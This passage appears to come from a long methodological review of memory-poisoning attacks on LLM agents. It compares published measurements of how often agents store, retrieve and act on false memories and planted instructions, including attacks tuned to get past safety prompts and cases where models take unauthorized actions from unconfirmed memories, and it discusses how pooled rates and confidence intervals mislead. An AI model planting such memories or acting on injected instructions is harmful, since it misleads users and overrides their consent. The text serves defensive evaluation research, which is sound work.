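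Jin, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Tug-of-War Between Knowledge*, found that more capable models kept their own answers more often, but mainly when those answers were wrong. On one set of questions, ChatGPT kept its right answers against false evidence 18% of the time and its wrong answers against correct evidence 51% of the time. The weakest model, FLAN-T5-XL, did so 7% and 1% of the time. This tendency gives little protection against a false memory. The small advantage in keeping right answers was also inconsistent, since the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 kept them less often than the 7-billion-parameter version (8% against 13%).

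More recent results don't favor large models either. In *When Context Misleads*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave models several worked examples that all followed a false rule, such as a pseudoscientific law of physics, and then asked a question about the real world. The larger Qwen3 models were better at picking up a rule from the text, but no better at recognizing that it didn't apply. From the smallest to the largest model tested (0.6 to 14 billion parameters), accuracy on a general test of learning from examples rose from 44.85% to 72.25%. Among answers to the real-world questions that matched either the real or the false rule, the share that followed the real one fell from 27.58% to 24.12%.

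Among the leading models in the same test, the share ranged from 13.56% for Gemini 3.5 Flash to 55.08% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Training seems to affect the share. Two existing methods for teaching models to learn from examples lowered it by up to 14.95 points, while a new method that also trained models on rules they should not apply raised it by 9.20 points on average. These results concern repeated examples of a false rule, so they may not apply to a single false statement in memory.

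Jeripity Venkata's results, which do concern single statements, also show no advantage for more accurate models. GPT-5.5 answered the most questions correctly without any document (62.0%) and DeepSeek V3 the fewest (39.6%). When each model read the false sentence after giving its own answer, GPT-5.5 switched to the false answer 84.0% of the time and DeepSeek V3 53.4%. However, about a quarter of DeepSeek's replies gave neither answer, so its lower rate doesn't mean that it usually kept its original answer.

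More capable models therefore don't reliably adopt fewer false memories. A more capable model usually knows more, which gives it larger margins on factual questions, but it may also be better at using the text in its context, which would give a false memory more weight. Knowledge probably had the larger effect for the GPT backends in the June experiment. Knowledge helped little in Pan and colleagues' test of false office rules, where the two most accurate models followed the directly written rules most often.

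### Facts about a user

Textbook questions probably give a model its best chance of resisting a false memory. An assistant's memory mostly holds facts about the user that no model learned in training, such as where they live, which medicines they take or, in Pulipaka and colleagues' example, which brand of drink they prefer. In terms of the illustration, the margin between a true and a false address is close to zero, so even a small weight decides the answer.

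Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Benchmark and Diagnostic Study of Epistemic Admission in Shared Agent Memory*, tested models on invented facts, so the models had no relevant knowledge of their own. A team of agents wrote claims to a shared memory, and a separate model answered questions from that memory alone. When the memory held a false claim that no other entry contradicted, the model repeated it in 97% to 99% of tests. This was true of all four models, from Llama 3.1 8B to the far more capable Claude Opus 5.

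Restricting the model to the shared memory must have raised these rates. But an assistant asked for the user's home address must also rely on memory, unless it asks the user or searches another source. GPT-5.4 mini's steady answers to quiz questions are therefore very weak evidence that it would question a false address.

A test on facts about users would also need a different clean run. If the clean memory doesn't include the user's address, the agent can only guess or say it doesn't know. A false address in the poisoned run would then count as an answer shift but usually not as a harmful shift, because the agent would rarely have answered correctly in the clean run. The experimenter should put the true address in the clean memory and decide whether the false one replaces it or is stored beside it. If it replaces the true address, the agent will probably repeat it almost every time. If both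 remain, the result will depend on which one the memory system retrieves and, if it retrieves both, how the model chooses between them.

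## How often a false memory is stored, retrieved and used

A false address can mislead an assistant only if three things happen in order. The agent has to store it, retrieve it when the user asks a relevant question, and rely on it in the reply. The share of attempts that pass all three stages is the end-to-end success rate:

end-to-end success rate = write rate × retrieval rate × use rate

Each rate counts only the cases that passed the stage before. Suppose someone tries to plant 100 false memories. The agent stores 80, later retrieves 60 of those 80, and relies on 30 of those 60. The rates are 80%, 75% and 50%, and their product is 30%. The product is exact because the intermediate counts cancel:

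(80/100) × (60/80) × (30/60) = 30/100

Multiplying the rates at which false memories are stored, retrieved and used gives the exact overall rate only if all three describe the same cases. If a researcher measures the storage rate on one set of false memories and the use rate on another, the product is an estimate. It will be too low if the statements an agent readily stores are also the ones it readily uses.

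### One abbreviation for several stages

Researchers usually call their main result an attack success rate (ASR), but they use the term for different stages. Dash and colleagues use it for the write stage alone. Sunil, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents*, use it for the final result, in which a health-records agent looks up the wrong patient.

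| Study | What its ASR counts |
|---|---|
| Dash and colleagues | The planted entry is in memory after the session, whether or not it ever affects anything |
| Yang and colleagues | The agent obeys the planted instruction in the session where it first appears, before memory plays any part |
| Sunil and colleagues | The agent uses the wrong patient's number in answer to a later, clean question |
| Pulipaka and colleagues | The agent stores the false memory, retrieves it and acts on it |
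| Sakib and Das | The answer letter changes in any direction |

The abbreviation RSR, for retrieval success rate, also has two meanings. Yang and colleagues use it for the share of later tasks for which the memory system returned the planted text. Dash and colleagues count the stored entries that later influenced the agent's behavior, so their RSR combines retrieval and use.

Pulipaka and colleagues are inconsistent about which stage their range of 60% to 89% measures. Their introduction gives it as the rate at which agents retrieve false memories, but their abstract and results give it as the rate at which agents act on memories already retrieved.

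### Six models, stage by stage

Pulipaka and colleagues published the most detailed breakdown by model in May 2026. To test writing to memory, they gave each model a document containing planted text and an ordinary request about the document. They used 700 pairs of a document and a false statement. The statement concerned the user's preferences, beliefs or personal details in 500 pairs, and how an agent should act, such as where it should send files, in the other 200. A write counted only if a language model judge found that the stored entry had the intended meaning.

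For the later stages, they put 400 of these false statements into memory themselves and began new conversations or tasks without the document. Half of the conversations and tasks were on a subject related to the false memory. To measure retrieval, they had a separate small model, GPT-OSS-20B, choose the memories relevant to each question. To measure use, they always placed the false memory in the tested model's context, and a judge decided whether the reply or action reflected it. The judge did not compare the reply with one from a run without the false memory, so a reply that would have favored the same brand anyway could count as use.

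The table gives the results for false statements about preferences and personal details in related conversations, with 95% intervals. The last column is the product of the three rates.

| Model | Write rate | Retrieval rate | Use rate | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 99.4% ± 0.7 | 94% ± 5 | 42% ± 10 | 39% |
| GPT-5.5 | 99.8% ± 0.3 | 92% ± 6 | 54% ± 10 | 50% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 64.2% ± 4.2 | 91% ± 6 | 69% ± 9 | 40% |
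| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.6% ± 2.7 | 90% ± 5 | 83% ± 7 | 66% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 95.0% ± 1.9 | 91% ± 6 | 78% ± 8 | 67% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 96.2% ± 1.7 | 95% ± 5 | 85% ± 6.5 | 78% |

(The discussion in the appendix gives DeepSeek's write rate as 82.2%. If that is the right figure, its product is 66%, level with Gemini's.)

Multiplying the storage, retrieval and use rates gives almost the same overall rate for GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, but the models are weak at different stages. GPT-5.4 stored practically every false preference, then ignored more than half of those it retrieved. Claude refused or ignored over a third at the write stage but used most of those it later retrieved. If a new type of question led both models to use every false memory they retrieved, GPT-5.4's overall rate would rise to 93% and Claude's to only 58%.

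The retrieval rates barely differ, which is unsurprising because the same small model chose the memories every time. The rates reflect that model and the questions more than the six models in the table.

The products are also less certain than the write rates, because each use rate comes from only 100 conversations. The margins of error are roughly 10 points for GPT-5.4's product and 6 for Claude's. The products also depend on what counts as use. The judge scored each reply from 1 to 4 for the influence of the false memory, and any score above 1 counted. If only scores of 3 and 4 counted, GPT-5.4's use rate would be 32% and Claude's between 43% and 45%. The products would then be about 30% for GPT-5.4 and 26% for Claude, making GPT-5.4 slightly worse.

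GPT-5.4 stored 97.0% of false statements about how an agent should act, compared with 6.5% for Claude. The use rates in related tasks were 83% for GPT-5.4 and 60% for Claude. Multiplying the storage, retrieval and use rates gives about 79% for GPT-5.4 and 4% for Claude. Claude's advantage here comes almost entirely from storing fewer of these statements.

All of these totals are for questions related to the false memory. In unrelated conversations, the six models used a false preference at most 6% of the time, even when the memory was in their context. A false instruction affected 6% to 17% of unrelated agent tasks. A user who asks about many different subjects would therefore see far fewer effects than these totals suggest.

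The write rate also depends on the attack. With an older planted text from another research team, GPT-5.4 stored 3.0% of the false preferences, while DeepSeek V4 Pro stored 79.0%. This result makes GPT-5.4 look like one of the safest models, although it looked like one of the most vulnerable under the other text. In a further test of twenty phrasings, with 30 attempts each, GPT-5.4's write rate ranged from 0% to 100%.

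### Following the same memories through every stage

In an appendix, Pulipaka and colleagues followed 100 false preferences through storage, retrieval and use, so each model could use only what it had stored itself. The counts below are calculated from their percentages.

| | GPT-5.4 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts | 100 | 100 |
| Stored | 94 | 72 |
| Stored and retrieved | 90 | 63 |
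| Stored, retrieved and used | 41 | 52 |

GPT-5.4 and Claude have nearly equal products, 39% and 40%, but their coupled rates are further apart. GPT-5.4's coupled rate is 41%, close to its product, while Claude's is 52%, 12 points above its product. With 100 attempts per model, the 11-point gap between the coupled rates could still be chance.

Part of Claude's increase comes from the write stage, where it stored 72% of these 100 false preferences, compared with 64.2% of the full 500. The larger part comes from the use stage, where Claude used 52 of the 63 memories it had stored and retrieved (83%), compared with 69% when the researchers supplied all the memories.

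A likely reason is that storage and use are related, which multiplying separately measured rates does not take into account. When all 100 false preferences were placed in its context, Claude used 53 of the 72 it had been willing to store (74%) and, by subtraction, 16 of the 28 it had been unwilling to store (57%). The numbers are small, but the difference makes sense because a statement that looks suspicious in a document may also look suspicious in memory.

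The coupled rates for GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Kimi K2.6 were 58%, 74% and 69%, all higher than the products. The appendix has no coupled rate for DeepSeek.

Pulipaka and colleagues tested the stages separately anyway, to find out which stage had failed and to get equally large samples for every model. Sample size mattered for the false instructions. In the coupled test, Claude stored only 3 of 100 and later acted on all 3, a use rate of 100%, but three cases are too few to rule out a true rate as low as about 30%. The separate test, with 100 cases, gave a rate of 60%, give or take 9 points. The separate rates are therefore better for finding the weak stage, while the coupled rates are better for estimating the overall risk.

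An estimate by Pulipaka and colleagues shows what can go wrong when rates from different tests are combined. In unrelated tasks, the small model that selects memories retrieved 12 of the 66 false instructions Gemini had stored, and Gemini acted on 5 of those 12, or 42%. A similarity search would have retrieved all 66. The estimate applies the 42% measured on those 12 to all 66, which gives an estimated end-to-end rate of 27.5%.

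But the selecting model had picked those 12 as relevant, so Gemini was probably more likely to act on them than on the rest. When the researchers gave Gemini every stored memory, it acted on 7 of the 66, an end-to-end rate of 7%. That rate is probably much closer to what a similarity search would produce.

### One model in two agents

Dash and colleagues kept the model fixed and changed the agent around it, the reverse of Sakib and Das's experiment. Their benchmark, MPBench (June 2026), has 3,240 test cases in which an agent comes across planted text during ordinary work, such as reading a file or an email. They ran it on two agent programs, OpenClaw and HERMES, with GPT-OSS-120B as the model in both.

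After each session, a judge checked whether the planted content was in memory. If it was, the researchers opened a new session with a related question and checked whether the content influenced the agent. The first rate therefore measures storage, and the second measures retrieval and use together. The table gives the averages over all types of planted text, then the results for plausible false facts, which are closest to the false memories discussed here.

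| | OpenClaw | HERMES |
|---|---|---|
| Write rate, all types | 34.25% | 66.67% |
| Later influence once stored, all types | 17.40% | 64.70% |
| Product | 6% | 43% |
| Write rate, plausible false facts | 8.33% | 64.50% |
| Later influence once stored, plausible false facts | 5.93% | 42.12% |
| Product | 0.5% | 27% |

With the same model, the end-to-end rate was about seven times as high in HERMES as in OpenClaw, and about 55 times as high for plausible false facts. The HERMES averages include a sixth type of planted text, a reusable procedure, which OpenClaw cannot store. Including it has little effect on the comparison, because the products for HERMES average 44% on the five types that both agents can store.

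Dash and colleagues attribute the gap to two design choices. HERMES has a looser policy on what to save, and it summarizes its memory once the memory reaches 2,200 characters, which gives planted text more chances to enter. It also copies its saved memory into the system prompt at the start of every session, so the model always has any false entry in its context. In OpenClaw, the model sees an old entry only if the agent calls a search tool. OpenClaw's lower rate of later influence may therefore mean that the model rarely read the false entry, not that it read the entry and was not influenced by it.

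Dash and colleagues also report averages for the two agents, with a write rate of 50.46% and a later-influence rate of 41.05%. Multiplying these gives 21%, which matches neither agent, since it is more than three times OpenClaw's product and about half of HERMES's.

A single agent can also be weak at different stages for different kinds of command. OpenClaw stored 18.25% of direct commands to remember something and 67.89% of conditional commands, which took effect only after a common reply from the user. Once stored, the direct commands influenced 44.23% of later sessions and the conditional ones 13.79%. Multiplying the two rates gives about 8% for direct commands and 9% for conditional ones, although the write rates alone would make the conditional commands seem almost four times as dangerous.

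### How much of the write rate belongs to the model

MPBench used a single model, so its results can't show whether the agent program matters more than the model. Pulipaka and colleagues varied both. They rebuilt the set-ups in which GPT, Claude and Gemini models normally run, partly from leaked system prompts. Each set-up included the system prompt, the memory tool, the place where memories appear and the format of uploaded documents. They ran each of three models in every set-up, on 100 test cases. The table shows the write rates.

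| Model | GPT-style set-up | Claude-style set-up | Gemini-style set-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 97% | 3% | 1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 77% | 36% | 9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 98% | 46% | 80% |

Claude seems far more resistant than GPT-5.5 when each model runs in its usual set-up, where Claude stored 36% of the false memories and GPT-5.5 stored 97%. But GPT-5.5 stored only 3% in the Claude-style set-up. Changing the set-up shifted GPT-5.5's rate by more than the gap between any two models in the same set-up. The attack may explain some of this shift, because the planted text shared vocabulary with the GPT-style set-up and may have suited it best.

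The storage rate still depends on the model. In the GPT-style set-up, where all three models did worst, Claude stored 56% of the false instructions for agents, while GPT-5.5 stored 94% and Gemini stored all of them.

In some products, a separate model called a memory manager decides what to remember. Pulipaka and colleagues also tested this arrangement. The manager read only the user's question and the assistant's reply, not the document, so it could save a false statement only if the statement appeared in the reply. They recorded six assistants' replies for 70 documents and gave the same replies to five managers. Averaged over the assistants, the write rate was 24.3% with Claude Haiku 4.5 as manager and 63.8% with Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite.

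They conclude that the choice of manager matters more than the choice of assistant, but their table supports this only if Claude Sonnet 4.6 is left out. Averaged over the managers, the assistants' rates ranged from 11% for Claude Sonnet to 57% for DeepSeek V4 Pro, a wider range than the managers' rates covered. Without Claude Sonnet, the lowest assistant rate was 29%, for GPT-5.5, and the choice of manager made the larger difference.

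Changing the system prompt can affect the write rate more than switching models does. When the researchers added safety instructions that another program had refined by trial and error, GPT-5.4's write rate for false preferences fell from 99.4% to zero, and Kimi K2.6's fell from 95.0% to 6.2%. An attack adapted to the new instructions raised GPT-5.4's rate to only 2.6%, but Kimi's to 64.6%. A write rate measured without such instructions may therefore be a poor guide to a product that has them. Even a rate measured with them may rise once attackers adapt.

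The laboratory set-ups seem realistic enough. On the public websites, ChatGPT and Claude each stored 24 of 25 planted memories, Kimi stored 22 and Gemini stored 16. The researchers picked only attacks that had already worked on the same model in the laboratory, so these counts don't estimate the write rate.

### True memories can protect an agent

A false record can be less likely to reach the model when the memory already holds true records on the same subject. Sunil and colleagues tested this in January 2026 with an agent that answers questions about hospital records. They repeated Dong and colleagues' conversation-based attack on a shared memory, using false records that linked one patient's number to another patient. They then asked the agent how long the first patient's last stay in intensive care was, and counted the attack as successful if the agent looked up the second patient instead.

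The agent retrieved the stored records whose text was most similar to the question. Sunil and colleagues varied how many records it retrieved and whether its memory started empty or with six true records, two of them about the patient in question.

| Memory before the attack | Records retrieved | GPT-4o mini: false record retrieved | GPT-4o mini: wrong patient | Llama 3.1 8B: wrong patient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
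| Empty | 3 | 100% | 62% | 53% |
| Six true records | 3 | 27% | 7% | 0% |
| Six true records | 5 | 50% | 20% | 13% |
| Six true records | 10 | 100% | 38% | 27% |

In the June 2026 experiment, adding six true records cut GPT-4o mini's failures from 62% to 7% without any change to the model. The question named only the first patient, so it more closely resembled true records that named only that patient than false records that named two.

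Retrieving more records removed much of the protection. The last two rows used four planted records instead of two, but that alone made little difference when three records were retrieved. With ten retrieved, the agent probably saw its whole memory, which held six true records and four false ones.

GPT-4o mini's use rate, the number of failures divided by the number of retrievals, was 62% when the memory began empty and 38% when the agent retrieved ten records, although the model received a false record every time in both cases. True records therefore seem to help both by displacing false ones from the search results and by giving the model correct examples to follow.

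The same division doesn't work for Llama because Sunil and colleagues explain its "injection success rate" as the share of cases in which the agent stored a false record, but GPT-4o mini's as the share in which it retrieved one. Llama's rate stayed above 93% throughout, so the fall in its failures must come from retrieval, use or both.

This small study used one pair of patients, one test question and 50 versions of the planted text. Some of the percentages are also hard to explain. For example, one of Llama's injection rates is 99.95%, which 50 attempts can't produce. The direction of the effect is clear, but the exact figures deserve little weight. Sunil and colleagues suggest that real hospital systems, with millions of records, would be much harder to attack. That is plausible for patients with many true records, but results for a new patient with none would be closer to those in the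 first row of the table.

### Five memory systems with one model

Yang and colleagues found a similar effect in a larger test, their MemoryDojo benchmark. They recorded each stage as well as the final results given earlier. The first three columns below show GPT-5.6 Luna's results on series of tasks within one kind of work, such as banking or travel. The last two come from a harder test, in which the series mixed several kinds of work and the memory already held about 50 harmless conversations.

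| Memory system | Runs in which stored | Later tasks in which retrieved | Used when retrieved | Retrieved, long history | Used when retrieved, long history |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | 97.9% | 93.4% | 47.1% | 38.0% | 12.3% |
| Graphiti | 100.0% | 30.6% | 30.4% | 5.3% | 29.0% |
| Letta | 95.7% | 72.2% | 64.1% | 7.9% | 0.0% |
| Mem0 | 77.4% | 71.7% | 29.3% | 19.4% | 13.3% |
| Memora | 98.9% | 92.8% | 32.1% | 44.2% | 12.0% |

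The retrieval rates here cover all later tasks, including those in runs where the system never stored the planted text. Multiplying all three columns would therefore count failures to store the text twice. For Mem0, this would give 16%, but the agent carried out the instruction in 21% of later tasks.

In the first test, all the systems except Mem0 stored the planted text almost every time but differed in the later steps. Graphiti stored it in every run but retrieved it for fewer than a third of later tasks. Yang and colleagues inspected one earlier run, with a simpler planted text, and found that Graphiti had stored the text word for word, but its search returned short facts about how things are related, which left out the instruction. Mem0 uses a language model to extract facts from each session, which may be why the instruction sometimes wasn't stored.

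The long history changed the ranking. Letta had the highest share of affected tasks in the first test and none in the last. The mix of tasks explains part of this drop, but not most of it. Letta retrieved the planted text for 55.7% of the same mixed tasks without the long history and 7.9% with it. A-MEM's and Memora's retrieval rates also fell by more than 30 percentage points when the history was added, while their use rates stayed just above 10%. For these two, the older conversations seem to have reduced the planted text's effect by competing with it for space in the search results.

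The use rate also depends on how persuasive the planted text is. Before Yang and colleagues tuned the text, GPT-5.6 Luna with Letta followed it in 23.6% of the tasks for which Letta retrieved it. After tuning, this rose to 64.1%, while the retrieval rate rose only from 64.9% to 72.2%.

MemoryDojo also shows a limit of the three-stage formula, which assumes that the agent stores a false memory only once. An agent that acts on a planted instruction may save a record of what it did, and that record can also contain the instruction. With the tuned text, 53% of Letta's successful retrievals and 50% of A-MEM's returned both an original entry and a later one. In those cases, deleting the original entry would not have been enough to stop the attack. Later tasks are also not independent trials, because an early success can make the next one more likely.

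### The stages in the June 2026 experiment

Sakib and Das put the false information in the agent's memory themselves, so they didn't test the write stage. They then recorded only whether the answer letter changed. Their answer-shift rates therefore combine retrieval, use and ordinary variation between runs. Let *r* be the share of questions for which the agent retrieved a false memory, *s* the share of answers that changed when it did, and *v* the share that changed when it didn't. Then

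answer-shift rate = *r* · *s* + (1 − *r*) · *v*

They report only the left-hand side. Phi3-14B's rate of 21.4% could mean that the agent retrieved a false memory for every question and changed 21.4% of its answers. If *v* was close to zero, it could also mean that the agent retrieved one for half of the questions and changed about 43% of those answers, which would make Phi3-14B look twice as easy to mislead.

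All four backends used the same memory store, but *r* could still differ between them if the backend also does the planning, because a model that is sure of its answer may skip the memory. In that case, GPT-5.4 mini may have changed only one answer out of 266 because it rarely read a false statement, not because it read many and rejected them. This is worth checking because the model's results in MemoryDojo varied enormously with the memory system. A log of the entries retrieved for each question would have been enough to check it.

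An outsider who can't edit the memory directly would also need the agent to store the false fact. As a rough illustration, suppose the 7.80% rate applied to every false fact that an agent stored. About 0.6% of attempts would then change an answer in OpenClaw, which stored 8.33% of plausible false facts, and about 5% would in HERMES, which stored 64.50%.

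## How a pooled rate misleads, and what to report with it

That illustration treated 7.80% as if it applied to agents in general, but the figure depends heavily on which four backends Sakib and Das happened to test. It is a pooled rate, meaning all the changed answers divided by all the questions, over every backend and domain together. If backend *j* answered *n*ⱼ of the *N* questions and changed a share *r*ⱼ of its answers, then

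pooled rate = Σⱼ (*n*ⱼ/*N*) · *r*ⱼ

A pooled rate is an average of the backends' individual rates, weighted by the number of questions each backend answered.

### The choice of models sets the average

Sakib and Das gave all four backends the same 266 questions, so each has a weight of one quarter:

(0.4% + 1.9% + 7.5% + 21.4%)/4 = 7.8%

Phi3-14B accounts for 57 of the 83 changed answers. If it were replaced by a second copy of GPT-5.4 mini, also with one changed answer, the pooled rate would fall from 7.80% to 2.5% (27 of 1,064). If GPT-5.4 mini were instead replaced by a second Phi3-14B, the rate would rise to 13.1%. The agent, the questions and the false memories are the same in all three cases. Sakib and Das note that the aggregate hides substantial variation between models, but someone who sees the 7.80% in another paper's introduction won't know that.

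The pooled rate also depends on how many questions each backend is asked. If the experimenters had asked GPT-5.4 mini four times as many questions as the others, and its own rate of changed answers had stayed the same, the pooled rate would have been 4.6%.

The macro-average avoids this second problem because it is the plain mean of the cell rates, so each cell (one backend tested on one domain) counts equally whatever its size. For the twelve cells here, it is 8.3%. This is higher than the pooled rate because cybersecurity, where Phi3-14B changed the largest share of its answers, has only 22% of the questions but a third of the cells. The macro-average still depends on the choice of models. If a second GPT-5.4 mini replaced Phi3-14B, it would be 2.6%. The median cell rate, 3.8%, is less sensitive to one extreme model, but a reader who saw only the median would not know that such a model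 existed.

Unequal numbers of questions can even reverse a comparison, an effect called Simpson's paradox. Here is a made-up test of two memory systems, each used with one model that is easily misled and one that is not.

| | Easily misled model | Steady model | Pooled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory system A | 24 of 100 (24%) | 6 of 300 (2%) | 30 of 400 (7.5%) |
| Memory system B | 60 of 300 (20%) | 1 of 100 (1%) | 61 of 400 (15.3%) |

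System B has the lower answer-shift rate with both models, but its pooled rate is twice as high because most of its questions went to the easily misled model. This can't happen within Sakib and Das's experiment, because they gave each model the same number of questions. It could still happen when someone compares their 7.80% with a pooled rate from another study, since the two studies will rarely have the same mix of models.

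### The worst domain changes when one model leaves

Pooling over backends also affects the comparison between domains.

| Domain | All four backends | Without Phi3-14B |
|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | 26 of 232 (11.2%) | 6 of 174 (3.4%) |
| Networking | 31 of 392 (7.9%) | 13 of 294 (4.4%) |
| Machine learning | 26 of 440 (5.9%) | 7 of 330 (2.1%) |

Cybersecurity looks clearly worst with all four backends included, but networking looks worst without Phi3-14B. Phi3-14B made 20 of the 26 changes in cybersecurity, so the first column mostly reflects that one model's results. Someone who used that column to decide where to add safeguards for an agent that runs on Gemma2-9B would get the order wrong.

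Either order could be due to chance, however. If cybersecurity and networking had the same true rate, a gap as large as the one between 11.2% and 7.9% would still appear about one time in six, by an ordinary test. A gap like the one between 3.4% and 4.4% would appear even more often. Differences as large as those among Phi3-14B's three rates would appear by chance only about one time in 43, but Phi3-14B was the most striking of four backends, and chance is more likely to produce such a result in one of four backends than in a single backend tested alone. The data therefore offer some evidence that Phi3-14B did worse on these cybersecurity questions, but very little that cybersecurity is a more vulnerable subject.

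### Seven models, one of them far from the average

An August 2026 benchmark, *When Memory Becomes Authority* (Zhan, Guo and colleagues, 2026), has an even more lopsided average. It tests what happens when an agent condenses a conversation into short memories and loses track of who said what. In one example, a tool returns a third party's report that the user's home city is Asterhaven, an invented place. The user never confirms this, but the agent stores only that Asterhaven is the user's home city. Later, the user asks for something that requires a home city without naming one.

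The agent fails if it fills in the unconfirmed value and makes the corresponding tool call. This counts as a failure even if the value is correct, because the user never approved it. The measure is therefore a rate of unauthorized actions and can't be compared with an answer-shift rate. It is useful here because of how it varies between models.

Zhan and colleagues gave seven models the memory directly, bypassing storage and retrieval. In one condition, the memory was plain text with no source. In another, the same text came with a correct label of the claim's authority and instructions that such a claim could not settle a protected detail without the user's confirmation. They ran each model on 350 cases per condition at a temperature of zero.

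| Model | Unauthorized actions, no label | Unauthorized actions, correct label |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 mini | 56.3% | 33.1% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 38.6% | 1.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 54.3% | 1.4% |
| Qwen3.7-Max | 46.6% | 1.4% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 52.0% | 1.1% |
| GLM-5.2 | 52.0% | 1.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 52.6% | 0.6% |
| Mean | 50.3% | 5.8% |

Without labels, the mean is a fair summary, since every model except DeepSeek-V4-Pro is within 6 points of it. With labels, the mean of 5.8% is not close to any model's rate. It is about a sixth of GPT-5.4 mini's rate and more than three times the highest rate among the other six models. GPT-5.4 mini produced 116 of the 142 failures, and without it the rate would be 1.2%. Each model had the same number of cases, so the pooled rate equals the mean of the models' rates, and reporting one instead of the other would not have revealed the problem.

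The outlier, GPT-5.4 mini, changed only one of its 266 quiz answers. It probably resisted false textbook facts because it knew the right answers, but that knowledge doesn't help it decide whether a label should block an action. Its failure rate was high in more than one condition. When Zhan and colleagues gave every memory the strictest label, which most of these cases already had, it still failed 34.6% of the time and accounted for 121 of the 125 failures.

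The pooled rate of 5.8% also hides a difference between kinds of claim. Zhan and colleagues tested seven kinds, with 50 cases of each per model. For six of them, the pooled failure rate with correct labels was between 2.6% and 5.4%. For the seventh, in which the memory recorded the assistant's suggestion as the user's decision, it was 17.7%, or 62 of 350. The published table doesn't split these 62 failures by model, but the other six models had only 26 failures in total, so GPT-5.4 mini must have had at least 36, a failure rate of at least 72% on its 50 cases of this kind.

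In another part of the benchmark, Zhan and colleagues tested how often each model turned an unapproved claim into a plain fact when writing memories itself. They ran each of the seven models with each of seven sets of memory-writing instructions. GPT-5.4 mini had one of the lowest average rates (6.0%, against 30.4% for Gemini 3.1 Pro), mainly because it left most such claims out of memory. Differences between models accounted for 63% of the variation among the 49 combinations, differences between instructions for 21%, and particular pairings of the two for the remaining 16%.

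In a similar calculation on Sakib and Das's twelve cell rates, the backend accounts for about 83% of the variation, the domain for 5% and particular pairings of the two for 12%, with chance variation mixed into all three. A report on this experiment can therefore average over domains with fairly little loss, but averaging over backends would hide most of the variation.

### How uncertain the individual rates are

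Splitting a pooled rate into smaller pieces makes each piece less certain, so each needs an interval. A 95% interval comes from a method whose ranges would contain the true rate in 95% of repeated experiments. The textbook formula for a rate *p* measured on *n* questions is

*p* ± 1.96 √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*)

The confidence interval formula fails for rates near zero. GPT-5.4 mini changed none of its 58 cybersecurity answers, so the formula gives an interval from 0% to 0%. That implies certainty that the model never changes an answer, which 58 questions can't establish. For its one change in 266 answers, the interval runs from −0.4% to 1.1%, which includes impossible negative rates.

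Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, tested the formula on simulated results. The CLT, or central limit theorem, justifies the formula when samples are large. With 100 questions, intervals that should have contained the true rate 95% of the time did so only 92.5% of the time, and the shortfall was larger with smaller samples. They add that a large benchmark made up of small sub-tasks has the same problem, because each sub-task needs its own analysis.

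An exact interval, also called a Clopper–Pearson interval, starts from the probability of the observed result. If the true rate is *p*, the probability of no changes in 58 independent questions is (1 − *p*)^58. The upper limit is the rate at which this probability falls to 2.5%:

(1 − *p*)^58 = 0.025, so *p* = 6.2%

GPT-5.4 mini's true rate on cybersecurity questions like these could therefore be as high as 6.2%, which is close to the pooled 7.80%. The result is much weaker than it looks when printed as 0.00%.

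Bowyer and colleagues consider exact intervals wider than necessary and recommend either a Bayesian interval or the Wilson interval, whose limits are

(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z* √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

with *z* = 1.96. For GPT-5.4 mini's 1 change in 266 this gives 0.07% to 2.1%, and for Phi3-14B's 57 it gives 16.9% to 26.7%. These two intervals are nowhere near each other. The pooled rate's own interval is 6.3% to 9.6%, and of the four backends only Gemma2-9B has a rate inside it.

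#### Questions that belong together

All these intervals assume that the questions are independent, which may not be true. If one false statement about firewalls bears on five questions, the five answers may well change together, and they would then provide less information than five unrelated answers.

Zhan and colleagues built their 350 cases from only 50 conversation histories, so they treated the histories as the independent units. A complete agent that labeled its own memories took no unauthorized actions in the 350 cases. The Wilson interval for 0 of 350 would have an upper limit of 1.1%, but theirs, based on 50 histories, has an upper limit of 7.1%.

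In *Correcting Prompt Dependence in LLM Benchmarks*, Llewellyn, Thornton and colleagues (2026) grouped attack prompts by similarity of meaning and found that the usual methods overstated the number of independent prompts by a factor of 1.3 to 5.6. Nobody has done this for Sakib and Das's questions. If the largest factor applied, their 266 questions would count as about 48 independent ones, and Phi3-14B's interval would widen to roughly 12% to 35%, which would still exclude the rates of the other three backends.

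#### What the interval is about

Anyone reporting an interval should also state what it estimates. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (US National Institute of Standards and Technology, 2026) distinguishes a model's accuracy on the exact questions in a benchmark from its accuracy on the wider population of similar questions. Estimates of the second are less certain because the benchmark contains only a sample of those questions. The same distinction applies to answer shifts, and the intervals given here for the quiz experiment are for the wider population.

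Readers may generalize a pooled rate over several models to other models, but an interval based on questions doesn't cover that generalization. Zhan and colleagues report an interval of 4.9% to 6.7% around their pooled rate of 5.8%. It correctly describes the uncertainty from the choice of histories with the seven models held fixed, but none of the seven has a rate inside it. For Sakib and Das, a rough calculation that treats the four backends as a random sample of all backends gives a margin of error of about 15 percentage points around 7.80%. Part of that range is below zero, so the method is a poor fit, but it gives a fair idea of how little four models can establish about models in general.

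### Testing whether the backends really differ

Before reporting one rate for several backends, an experimenter can test whether they could plausibly share one. The standard choice is a chi-square test. If all four backends had the same true rate, each should change about 83/4 = 20.75 answers and keep about 245.25. The test squares the gap between each observed count and this figure, divides by the figure, and adds up the results:

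(19.75² + 15.75² + 0.75² + 36.25²) × (1/20.75 + 1/245.25) ≈ 102

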